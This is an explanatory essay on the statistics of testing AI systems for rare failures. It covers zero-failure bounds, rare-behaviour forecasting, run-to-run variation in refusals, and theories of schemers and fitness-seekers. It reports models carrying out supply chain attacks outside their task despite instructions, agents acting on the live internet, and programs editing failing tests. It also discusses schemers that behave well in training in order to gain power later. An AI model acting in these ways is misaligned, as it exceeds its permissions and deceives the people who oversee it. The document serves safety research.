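Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance q of failure, and sees no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q, so q ≈ 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the tester would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an approximate upper bound on q with 95% confidence.

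After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001. A system with exactly that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, but would still pass this test one time in twenty. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

When some trials do fail, the observed share of failures estimates q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), so n matters when interpreting figures such as those from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, attacked targets outside its task in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried such an attack through in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in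 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, which would fit both percentages, the standard errors would be 6.6 and 3.5 percentage points. The gap between the first two models would then be about three times its standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But zero attacks in 48 runs would only put an upper bound of about 6% on GPT-5.5's rate, which would be barely distinguishable from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

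These are rates per run, where a run is one whole attempt at a task and may include many sampled decisions. They also apply to particular test conditions. AISI had switched off the OpenAI classifiers that normally block such activity, and it ran everything in simulation, which the models may have noticed. When AISI tried stricter instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Multiplying 29.2% by the number of times people use the model would be invalid, because ordinary use happens under different conditions.

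### Many samples from few prompts

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials. Repeated samples are independent evidence about the prompt that produced them, but they reveal very little about other prompts. Suppose a program always edits the failing test on ten of 1,000 tasks and never on the rest. A tester who picks 30 tasks at random and runs 100 attempts at each has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of picking no bad tasks and so seeing a clean record across all 3,000 attempts. One attempt at each of 3,000 randomly drawn tasks would almost certainly expose the fault. For a failure this concentrated, a clean record from 30 tasks bounds the share of bad tasks at about 3/30, or 10%, and a tester who enters n = 3,000 wrongly gets a bound of 0.1%.

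Miller gives the general formula for the variance of an average score. With n prompts and K samples of each, it is

Var = [Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n,

where x is a prompt's own average score and σ² is the variance of a single sampled score around it. More samples per prompt shrink only the second term. In his true/false example, going from one sample to two cuts the variance by a third, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. With 30 questions and 100 samples of each, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points. A tester who treated them as 3,000 independent trials would report 0.9.

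Prompts can also be related to one another. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. Miller measured this threefold increase on related questions, though *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for these calculations, attributes it to sampling the same item repeatedly.

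A good design therefore uses its trials on new prompts first. For the remaining trials, Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* proposes sampling each item until its estimate is precise enough. On a test with 200 items and ten planned rounds, it reports that this method saves 57% to 97% of the trials. However, the method does not make the chosen items any more like the ones the system will meet in use.

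AI agents carry out long tasks on a computer, and tests of them often include few situations because each one is expensive to build. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, agents unexpectedly took action on the live internet. This happened 19 times across 122 attempts at two security challenges, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The 122 attempts provide a good deal of evidence about those two challenges, but only two independent cases of how agents behave on security challenges in general.

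A record without failures has the same weakness. Six days after the model's release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how likely each query was to fail. A query that fails once in a thousand tries can look the same in a single test as one that never fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures too rare for the test to contain. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate p by sampling many responses. When the behaviour is one exact piece of text, they can instead multiply the model's probabilities for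 its tokens, which measures even a one-in-a-billion chance without sampling.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p, so the method extrapolates the top of the list. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many kinds of distribution, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) predicts that the scores at the far end follow a straight line:

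ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then read off the score for a much larger n.

Suppose the fitted line puts the top query in 100 at p = 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 at p = 10⁻³. The exponent halves from −6 to −3, and because the line is straight in ψ, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The top query in 10,000 should have p = 10⁻¹·⁵, about 3%, and the top query in 100,000 should have about 18%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably show no failures, yet some queries in a large deployment would fail regularly.

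Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from tests of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the highest p, which is worse for a developer than overestimating it, 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight line.

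They also varied the instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant, and predicted how often the model would choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it acts freely.

The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because checking larger ones would have cost too much. They assumed that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, so they could fail if a new kind of user appears or an attacker adapts. They also depend on which queries happened to be in the test, because the line was fitted to ten points. Elicitation probabilities are aleatory, but the assumption that the tail of their distribution follows this line could be wrong, so forecasts beyond the data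 also carry epistemic uncertainty.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two systems with the same failure rate can fail differently, one by making the same mistake every time and the other by making a new one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference, on the theory that a powerful AI with a wrong goal would fail consistently, while a muddled one would cause something more like an industrial accident. They divided each system's errors as follows:

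Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average response and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its responses around their average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the sum of the variances over all questions divided by the sum of the errors. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

The calculation is easiest with squared distances, which gave similar results to the other versions tried. For a question with four options, of which A is correct, each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The table gives the results for four imaginary systems.

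| Answers over many samples | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A 99% of the time, otherwise B | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Statisticians usually compute bias and variance over models retrained from different seeds. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and drew at least 30 responses per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so part of the variance they measured comes from the prompt rather than from sampling.

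The systems were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They were tested on GPQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge; SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to fix; and questions about attitudes relevant to safety. The experiments also included small models trained for the study to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step.

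Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that errors became less consistent in every setting as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so they also split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected in theory, but an agent cannot average over attempts when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a file.

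The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. Their errors on the hardest questions were slightly less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The paper concludes that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently and without pursuing any stable goal.

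The paper drew strong criticism online. One objection was that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence close to 1, yet it hardly ever errs and may be very good at reaching its goals. Players who follow the best strategy in a game of bluff also vary their moves on purpose. Another critic accepted the link with reasoning length but doubted the paper's explanation, because a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one, and the link would then come from the questions. Critics also complained that the abstract stressed the cases where larger models were less consistent, although in most comparisons larger models made more consistent errors or size had no effect.

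In reply, a member of the team apologised for the blog post accompanying the paper, which he said had been hasty, but defended the paper itself. He argued that labs train hard to reduce total error but put no comparable pressure on how it divides into bias and variance, so trends in that division are better evidence about future systems than thought experiments are. He also argued that a system hiding a bad goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers did not want. The revised summary by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and makes claims only about errors.

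The reply about hidden goals holds only for a system that acts on its goal in nearly every test response, as the last two rows of the table show. If a system takes one particular wrong action with probability q and otherwise behaves correctly, its squared bias is 2q² and its variance is 2q(1 − q), so the share due to variance is 1 − q. For a system that carried out the same deliberate sabotage in 1% of its responses, that share would be 0.99. When failures are rare, the share is nearly always high, so a high share is no evidence that the system lacks a stable goal. The finding about long reasoning is less vulnerable to this objection, because the two halves of each question's responses had similar accuracy.

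### Why bias is not epistemic uncertainty

Bias is a property of the system, whereas epistemic uncertainty depends on what somebody knows about the system. The two are easy to confuse because variance over repeated samples is aleatory, and total error splits into bias and variance much as the total scatter in an earthquake model splits into a permanent part and a random part. If a chatbot has given the same wrong answer 10,000 times out of 10,000, its bias is large, but its developers are hardly uncertain about it. Before a new model's first test, its developers are very uncertain about what it will do, even if it turns out to have no bias.

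A model's bias and its developers' ignorance of its behavior also have different remedies. More testing reduces the ignorance but not the bias. Retraining can reduce the bias, but afterwards the developers know less about the new weights than they knew about the old ones. Bias also requires a correct answer to measure against, whereas an analyst can be ignorant of how often a model writes in rhyme without having a view on whether it should.

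Measured values of bias and variance carry epistemic uncertainty. If a model fails a question in 0.5% of its responses, there is an 86% chance that 30 samples will contain no failures, in which case its estimated bias and variance on that question are both zero. The true values are positive, and a few thousand more samples would reveal them, but not the model's bias on questions that nobody has asked.

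## Variation between training runs of the same recipe

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers requests, but they depend partly on chance during training. A developer who runs the same recipe twice gets two models, which may misbehave at different rates and on different requests. Predicting what a recipe will produce requires knowing how much of the variation in models' behavior comes from the recipe, how much from the particular run and how much from the sampling of responses.

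### Dividing the variance between levels

To separate these sources of variation, a researcher can pretrain several models from each of several recipes, put each pretrained model through several post-training runs, and draw many responses from every finished model. Statisticians call this design nested because each run belongs to only one recipe.

The law of total variance divides the variation between the levels. For a single level of grouping it is

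Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | M]) + E[Var(Y | M)],

where M is the model, and Y is 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. E[Y | M] is the model's own rate, so the first term measures how much the rates of different models differ. The second term is the average variance of the responses from a single model.

Suppose that half the runs of a recipe produce a model that edits a failing test in 1% of its attempts, and the other half produce one that does so in 3%. The variance between runs is 0.01², or 0.0001. The average variance within a run is the mean of 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0195. The training run therefore accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance of a single attempt. Over 10,000 attempts by one model, the sampling variance of the average falls to about 0.000002, but the variance between runs stays at 0.0001 because every attempt uses the same weights. The training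 run then accounts for about 98% of the variance of the average.

Applying the law again at each level of the tree gives

Var(Y) = Var(μᵣ) + E[Var(μₚ | R)] + E[Var(μₛ | P)] + E[Var(Y | S)],

where R is the recipe, P the pretraining run and S the post-training run, and μᵣ, μₚ and μₛ are the average rates of all the models that descend from each. For a developer who has settled on a recipe, the first term drops out. For one who has a finished model, only the last term remains.

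### When runs drift apart

Researchers first noticed differences between seeds in small models. According to Chang and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues (2020) found that models differing only in their seed generalized differently to data unlike their training data. D'Amour and colleagues found that such models could have nearly the same overall accuracy but disagree about individual cases and score differently on measures of bias. They called this underspecification, meaning that many different models pass the developer's accuracy test equally well and the recipe does not determine which one training will produce. Early evidence about which stage of training matters more was mixed. Among BERT models, changing the pretraining seed affected predictions less than changing the seed for later training on a task, but it did affect scores on measures of bias.

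*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) examines when in training the differences between runs arise. It compares the next-token probabilities of five runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on a sample of 4,662 tokens. It measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

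The divergence between runs barely changed for the first 16 training steps. It then fell sharply until about step 256, while the models learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context and the runs moved apart again. After that the runs slowly converged, and larger models converged faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. All the models got better at predicting text throughout training, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the runs became more accurate while becoming less alike.

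The runs agreed best on frequent tokens and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. Many of the behaviours that worry developers are also rare, so agreement between runs on ordinary text is weak evidence that the runs will agree on those behaviours.

### Refusal rates in 150 models

Chang and colleagues applied the nested design to refusals. They used pretrained models from DataDecide, a public collection of models with one billion weights each, and each model they used had trained on 100 billion tokens. The 25 recipes differed only in their pretraining data. Every pretrained model then went through the same post-training, in which the seed changed only the order of the examples. Each post-trained model responded to 3,212 requests that it should have refused, and another language model judged whether each response was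 a refusal.

For each model, they computed the share of responses that were not refusals, then divided the variance of this share between the levels. The second column gives the main result, corrected for the judge's errors. The other columns are uncorrected and give results for a different judge and for harmless requests, which a model should answer.

| Source of variation | Main result (95% interval) | Second judge | Harmless requests |
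|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data recipe | 49% (12–70%) | 23% | 12% |
| Pretraining run | 32% (16–59%) | 49% | 72% |
| Post-training seed | 19% (11–37%) | 28% | 16% |

The intervals are wide because there were only 25 recipes, and those for the recipe and the pretraining run overlap almost completely. The order of the two also reversed with the second judge. Chang and colleagues therefore do not claim to know which matters more for requests that a model should refuse. But the figures show that retraining the same recipe can change the refusal rate about as much as changing the pretraining data.

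In absolute terms, the standard deviations were 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Sampling contributed only 0.15, because each model gave more than 64,000 responses. The error in estimating a recipe's average rate follows from

SE² = 2.7²/n + 2.1²/(nk),

where n is the number of pretraining runs and k is the number of post-training runs for each. A single model leaves a standard error of 3.4 points. Three pretraining runs with one post-training run each reduce it to 2.0, but four post-training runs of a single pretrained model only reduce it to 2.9. However many times a developer repeats the post-training, the error from one pretrained model stays above 2.7. This matters for anyone comparing two recipes by training one model from each. In the study, such a comparison put the two recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time,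 judged against the averages of all six models from each recipe.

### Which requests a model refuses

Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different requests, so Chang and colleagues also correlated models' non-refusal rates across individual requests. With only 20 responses per request, sampling noise would keep even identical models from correlating perfectly. The researchers therefore divided each correlation by the highest value the noise allowed. For models that shared a pretraining run, this typically raised the correlation from about 0.93 to about 0.98.

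| What the two models share | Correlation over requests |
|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 responses by hand, without knowing which model had produced them. The gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only a recipe was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's. Neither figure includes the noise correction. The gap is therefore not an artifact of the judge, though the judge may have exaggerated it.

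The requests that a model fails to refuse identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues measured how often a finished model failed to refuse each request. From these rates, they could search the models of all 75 pretraining runs and pick out the one from the same run every time. With 50 random requests, they succeeded 98% of the time. Identifying the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was much harder, and they did so for 24 of 50 models.

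So the data substantially affects how often a model refuses but has little effect on which requests it refuses. This is possible because a data recipe can raise or lower a model's refusal rate on most requests at once, which changes the average but not the correlation.

These results hold only for a fixed post-training recipe. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with examples from other public sources, the main recipe's judge-measured rate of non-refusal fell from 49% to 25%, a drop of about nine times the standard deviation between pretraining runs. Models built on the same pretrained weights but with different safety examples correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for separate runs with the same examples. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The share of variance due to the recipe therefore depends on how different the recipes in the study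 are. If the 25 recipes had also differed in their safety examples, the recipe's share of the variance in refusal rates would probably have been much larger than 49%.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

If the seed determined every random part of training, a developer could in principle reproduce a run's result by repeating it with the same seed. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed, which kept the initial weights and data order the same.

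The reruns did not reproduce the original run exactly. In a shorter test, the weights of runs from the same seed differed by about two parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of a full run, the first rerun was 94% as far from the original as a run from another seed would be. The likely cause is that a graphics processor adds numbers in an order that varies, and rounding makes the total depend on the order.

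After post-training, models from the three runs that used the same seed correlated at 0.844 on average, slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of this recipe and far below the 0.985 for models that share one pretraining run. In two further reruns, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

Knowing a run's seed therefore barely helps predict how the model will turn out, which supports treating the difference between runs as aleatory before training. The evidence comes from repeating one run of one recipe, and results might differ with other seeds or machines.

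### From one billion weights to the largest models

Only the largest companies can repeat this experiment on a frontier model, and they seldom have a reason to. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU hours for one pretraining run of a model with one billion weights. Another team trained ten models with seven billion weights each, using about 15,000 hours per model on an older GPU. The evidence on whether variation between runs shrinks as models get larger is therefore indirect.

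Some evidence suggests that variation between models shrinks slowly as they grow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much models of similar size disagree about the next token, across 72 comparisons of public models and a family of small models trained for the study. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. If this law continued to hold, models 1,000 times larger would disagree 1.7 to 4 times less. Disagreement was several times higher on some specialized text, such as chess games and mathematical proofs, than on ordinary text.

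For refusals, unlike next-token prediction, the trend with model size is unclear. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 150 million and 300 million weights. A new pretraining run reduced the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The reduction appears to shrink with size, but with the second judge it was smallest for the smallest models.

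Extrapolating from size cannot account for some other differences. Chang and colleagues left out the last stage of the recipe they followed, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Frontier developers rely heavily on such training. Their models also failed to refuse about 28% of the time, even after correcting for the judge's errors, so we can infer little from a standard deviation of 2.7 points about a model that fails once in 10,000 tries. A model with one billion weights cannot carry out a long project on a computer or reliably notice that it is being tested, so repeating its training cannot show whether larger models that can do these things would behave differently from seed to seed.

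### High and low path dependence

Alignment researchers have disagreed about how large this variation is. They call training path-dependent if small details, such as the seed or the order of the examples, strongly affect how the finished model behaves. If path dependence is high, what a model learns early shapes what it can learn later, and separate runs may develop different, lasting habits. If it is low, the data and the architecture determine the result, and later training erases early differences. In the law of total variance, the disagreement is about the size of the two middle terms, which cover pretraining and post-training runs.

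If training is highly path-dependent, early habits persist, so a test midway through training is informative about the finished model. But another company could follow the same recipe and get a model with different habits. If path dependence is low, the second company would get much the same model, but the mid-training test could be misleading.

The forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that path dependence is high in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. It relies on results from two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. The main difference between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained for much longer on more data. Researchers had fine-tuned several copies of each model and measured the error at points on a straight line between two copies' weights. When the error stays low along the whole line,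 the two copies tend to generalize in the same way. The error stayed low between copies of RoBERTa but often rose between copies of BERT. Developers pretrain the largest models on most of their data only once, so the post infers that these models resemble BERT and that separate fine-tuning runs will generalize differently.

The post reportedly took about two hours to write and involved no experiments of its own. The later refusal study points to a different conclusion, at least for small models. Two post-training runs from one pretrained model correlated at 0.984 in which requests they refused, which indicates low path dependence, although their overall refusal rates still differed somewhat. Pretraining was much more path-dependent, with a correlation of 0.811. But the reruns suggest that this sensitivity extends to rounding errors, which would give a developer no obvious way to steer a run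 toward a better outcome.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for alternative outcomes of one narrow fine-tuning. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on examples of reckless financial advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too (an effect called emergent misalignment). They varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the weight adjustments over the course of training. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered that size, which might move a run from one solution to another. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the financial examples at least as well as the other but behaved better on general questions.

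Zhang and colleagues found no convincing case. The largest such gap between runs shrank as they asked more questions, as it would if it came from sampling noise. They conclude that the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that misbehave equally. Their result is evidence for low path dependence in this one fine-tuning, but they varied schedules rather than seeds, and every run started from the same pretrained model. If most of the variation arises in pretraining, as it did for the choice of requests in the refusal study, their design could not have found it.

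### Before and after training

Uncertainty from variation between runs changes from aleatory to epistemic once training ends. Suppose one in ten runs of a recipe produces a program that edits the failing test in 10% of its attempts, and the other nine produce programs that never do. Before training, the chance that the new program will edit the test on any given attempt is 1%. The developer knows these frequencies but cannot predict which kind of program the run will produce, so the uncertainty is aleatory.

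After training there is one set of weights, which makes an edit in either 0 or 10% of attempts. The developer's 10% probability of having a bad program now reflects ignorance of a fixed fact, and testing can reduce that ignorance. A bad program has only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of making no edits in 50 attempts. If the developer sees none, the probability that the program is bad falls from 10% to about 0.06%.

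A developer who keeps using the old label after training will get wrong answers. If the developer doesn't test the model and users make 1,000 attempts, the expected number of edited tests is ten under either label. But someone who treats each attempt as a fresh 1% chance will think at least one edited test is almost certain. The true probability is 10%, and if any tests are edited, there will be about 100. This is the ergodic assumption from earthquake analysis, applied to a permanent feature of one model instead of one site.

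A developer's test results apply mainly to the weights that were tested. If the developer trains the recipe again, the probability of a bad program returns to 10%. Real behaviours partly carry over between runs. In the refusal study, when one model failed to refuse a request at least nine times in ten, another model from the same pretraining run also did so in 75% of cases, and a model from a different run of the recipe did so in 61%.

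The example assumes that the developer knows how often a run turns out badly, which is rarely true. A developer who has examined k runs and found them all good can say with 95% confidence only that the share of bad runs is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). That bound is 26% after ten runs, 63% after three and 95% after one. A developer with a single run can learn almost everything about how that model behaves in the tested situations but almost nothing about how much runs vary, because estimating a variance takes at least two runs.

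The variance alone would still not describe the risk. In the example, nine runs in ten are harmless and the tenth is very bad, which gives a standard deviation between runs of 3 percentage points, close to the 2.7 that Chang and colleagues measured. Runs that all misbehave at slightly different rates could have the same standard deviation. It takes many runs to tell these cases apart.

The frequency of an outcome across runs still matters after one run has finished. For example, a regulator asked to approve a recipe for repeated use needs to know how often its runs turn out badly.

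### Errors that every run shares

Even a developer who could afford many runs would not learn everything by comparing them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show why, using a standard measure of prediction error called log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Even a perfect predictor has some loss, E, because text is partly unpredictable. If L̄ is the average loss of several models and L(pool) is the loss when their predictions are combined, then

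L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E].

The first bracket is the improvement from combining the models. It is zero when they all agree and grows as they disagree more, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it visible. The second bracket is the error that remains in the combined prediction. It is invisible because comparing the models with one another does not reveal it.

Suppose two models predict the toss of a fair coin, and one gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.9. Their average loss is 0.299 above that of a perfect predictor. Averaging their predictions to 0.8 only reduces this excess loss to 0.223, so their disagreement accounts for about a quarter of it. If both models had predicted 0.8, they would have agreed and still had an excess loss of 0.223.

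Both parts of the error shrink as models grow, and the invisible part shrinks faster. For the DataDecide models trained on one of the collection's data sets, the fitted exponents were 0.162 for the visible part and 0.240 for the invisible part, so making a model 100 times larger divides the visible part by about 2 and the invisible part by about 3. Disagreement between runs is therefore a better guide to the total error in large models than in small ones. How much better is uncertain, because the size of the invisible part depends on E, which nobody knows exactly.

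Methods that take less compute than full reruns miss more of the variation between runs. A developer can copy a partly trained model and finish training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such copies disagree less than independent runs do, by a share of about 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445, where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies have in common. The reduction is about 63% for copies that separate halfway through training and about 82% for copies that separate with a tenth of it left. Making variants through small add-on adjustments to a nearly finished model, a popular method that takes little compute, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. A developer who repeats only the last stage of training would therefore tend to underestimate how much full runs differ.

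Forcing the models to differ does not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement, the models disagreed more, but each predicted worse, and the combined prediction hardly improved.

These measurements concern the next word of a text, but the same gap exists for dispositions. Ten runs of one recipe share their data, their objectives and usually their safety tests. If all ten behave well in the tests, they vary little in those situations. They may still share a habit that appears only in situations the tests left out, and comparing their test results will not expose it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could estimate the shared error only because they could check predictions against the actual next word in real text. No such record exists for situations in which nobody has yet observed any of the models.

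## Not knowing which theory of learned goals is true

A developer can count how often a system misbehaves in any situation they can test. But nobody can safely give a program unsupervised control of a company's real servers just to see whether it would switch off the monitoring. The untested regime consists of situations like this, where a system will act but nobody can safely test its behaviour first. Predictions about these situations have to come from a theory of learned goals, and researchers hold several competing theories that are hard to tell apart by watching a well-behaved model.

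### Which motives training would select

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioural selection model. It treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", meaning anything inside a network that influences its actions. When an action earns a high reward, training strengthens the patterns that led to it. A pattern's fitness is how much it influences the deployed model's behaviour.

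To find the fittest patterns, Mallen and Shlegeris trace the consequences of an action in training. If a coding model's code passes its tests, the grader gives a high reward. Training then strengthens the patterns behind the action, and those patterns control the released model, which may gain power in the world. A pattern can favour actions that lead to any of these consequences, and training will keep it as long as those actions earn high rewards.

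Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sorts the fittest patterns into three families by what they aim at. Fitness-seekers aim at influence over the released model, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward. Schemers aim at something that comes after that influence, usually long-term power, and earn high rewards in training so that they survive to pursue it. Kludges combine narrower motives from earlier in the chain, such as making tests pass or flattering the user, which together produce highly rewarded actions.

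A program from any of these families might edit a failing test. A reward-seeker does it to raise its score, a kludge does it out of a habit that worked before, and a schemer does it because training would weaken a pattern that passed up the reward. Their behavior would differ in new situations. A reward-seeker that found a bug letting it write its own score would use it even with every test still failing. A kludge would probably ignore the bug, because its habits formed in situations without one.

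All three families behave about the same during training, so which one training produces depends on what Redwood calls implicit priors, the other properties that make training more likely to arrive at one pattern than another. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies everywhere, so training reinforces it in more situations than it reinforces any one part of a kludge. But a schemer also has to work out that high reward serves its long-term goal, and keep checking that it still does. This extra reasoning never changes what it does in training, so it may disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. These arguments are informal, and Redwood considers it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise at all, partly because developers may find ways to make well-meant motives almost as fit.

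The family of fitness-seekers also has members that training may not separate. One aims at the reward for a whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Another aims only at the return on its current action, which is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode. If γ is 1, every action's return equals that reward, and the two seekers behave identically. They would differ only where one action could gain at another's expense. Redwood thinks the second might be safer, because taking power from people needs many actions and a pattern that cares only about the current one has less reason to help the rest.

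### Counting schemers

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is a report on whether AI systems will behave well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put his subjective probability of this at about 25% for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans. He assumed ordinary training methods, meaning pretraining followed by human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. The figure reflects his ignorance about what training does, and he did not mean that one training run in four would produce a model that behaves this way.

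One argument Carlsmith discusses is that, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer because there are "more" schemers among the models that score well. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, whereas almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to score well. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

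The strict version needs a premise about how training chooses. Let π(n) be the probability that training arrives at network n. Then

P(schemer | high score) = Σ π(n) over high-scoring schemers / Σ π(n) over all high-scoring networks.

The probability that training produces a schemer equals the share of schemers among high-scoring networks only if π(n), the probability that training reaches network n, is the same for all of those networks. If there are 1,000 high-scoring schemers for every other high-scoring network, but training is 1,000 times less likely to reach each schemer than each other network, the probability of a schemer is one half. Other values of π could give any value between 0 and 1.

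In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply a counting argument to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and about 10^430,096,561 functions give the right sum for all the examples. Nearly all of these functions are wrong about most other pairs, so counting them would lead one to expect the network to memorize its examples and fail on other pairs, but real networks learn to add.

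Networks can memorize in that way. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that score almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and these networks lie close to the ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For a die, we could treat the six faces as equally likely, or all the angles at which it might come to rest, but a die almost never comes to rest on a corner.

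Their reply defeats the strict argument, but the parallel with memorizing doesn't show that schemers are rare. A network that memorizes does badly on new examples of the same kind. Researchers have checked for this many times, but a schemer would pass the check. The success of ordinary training is therefore evidence that π is small for networks that fail ordinary tests, but it is very little evidence about π for networks that pass them and misbehave elsewhere.

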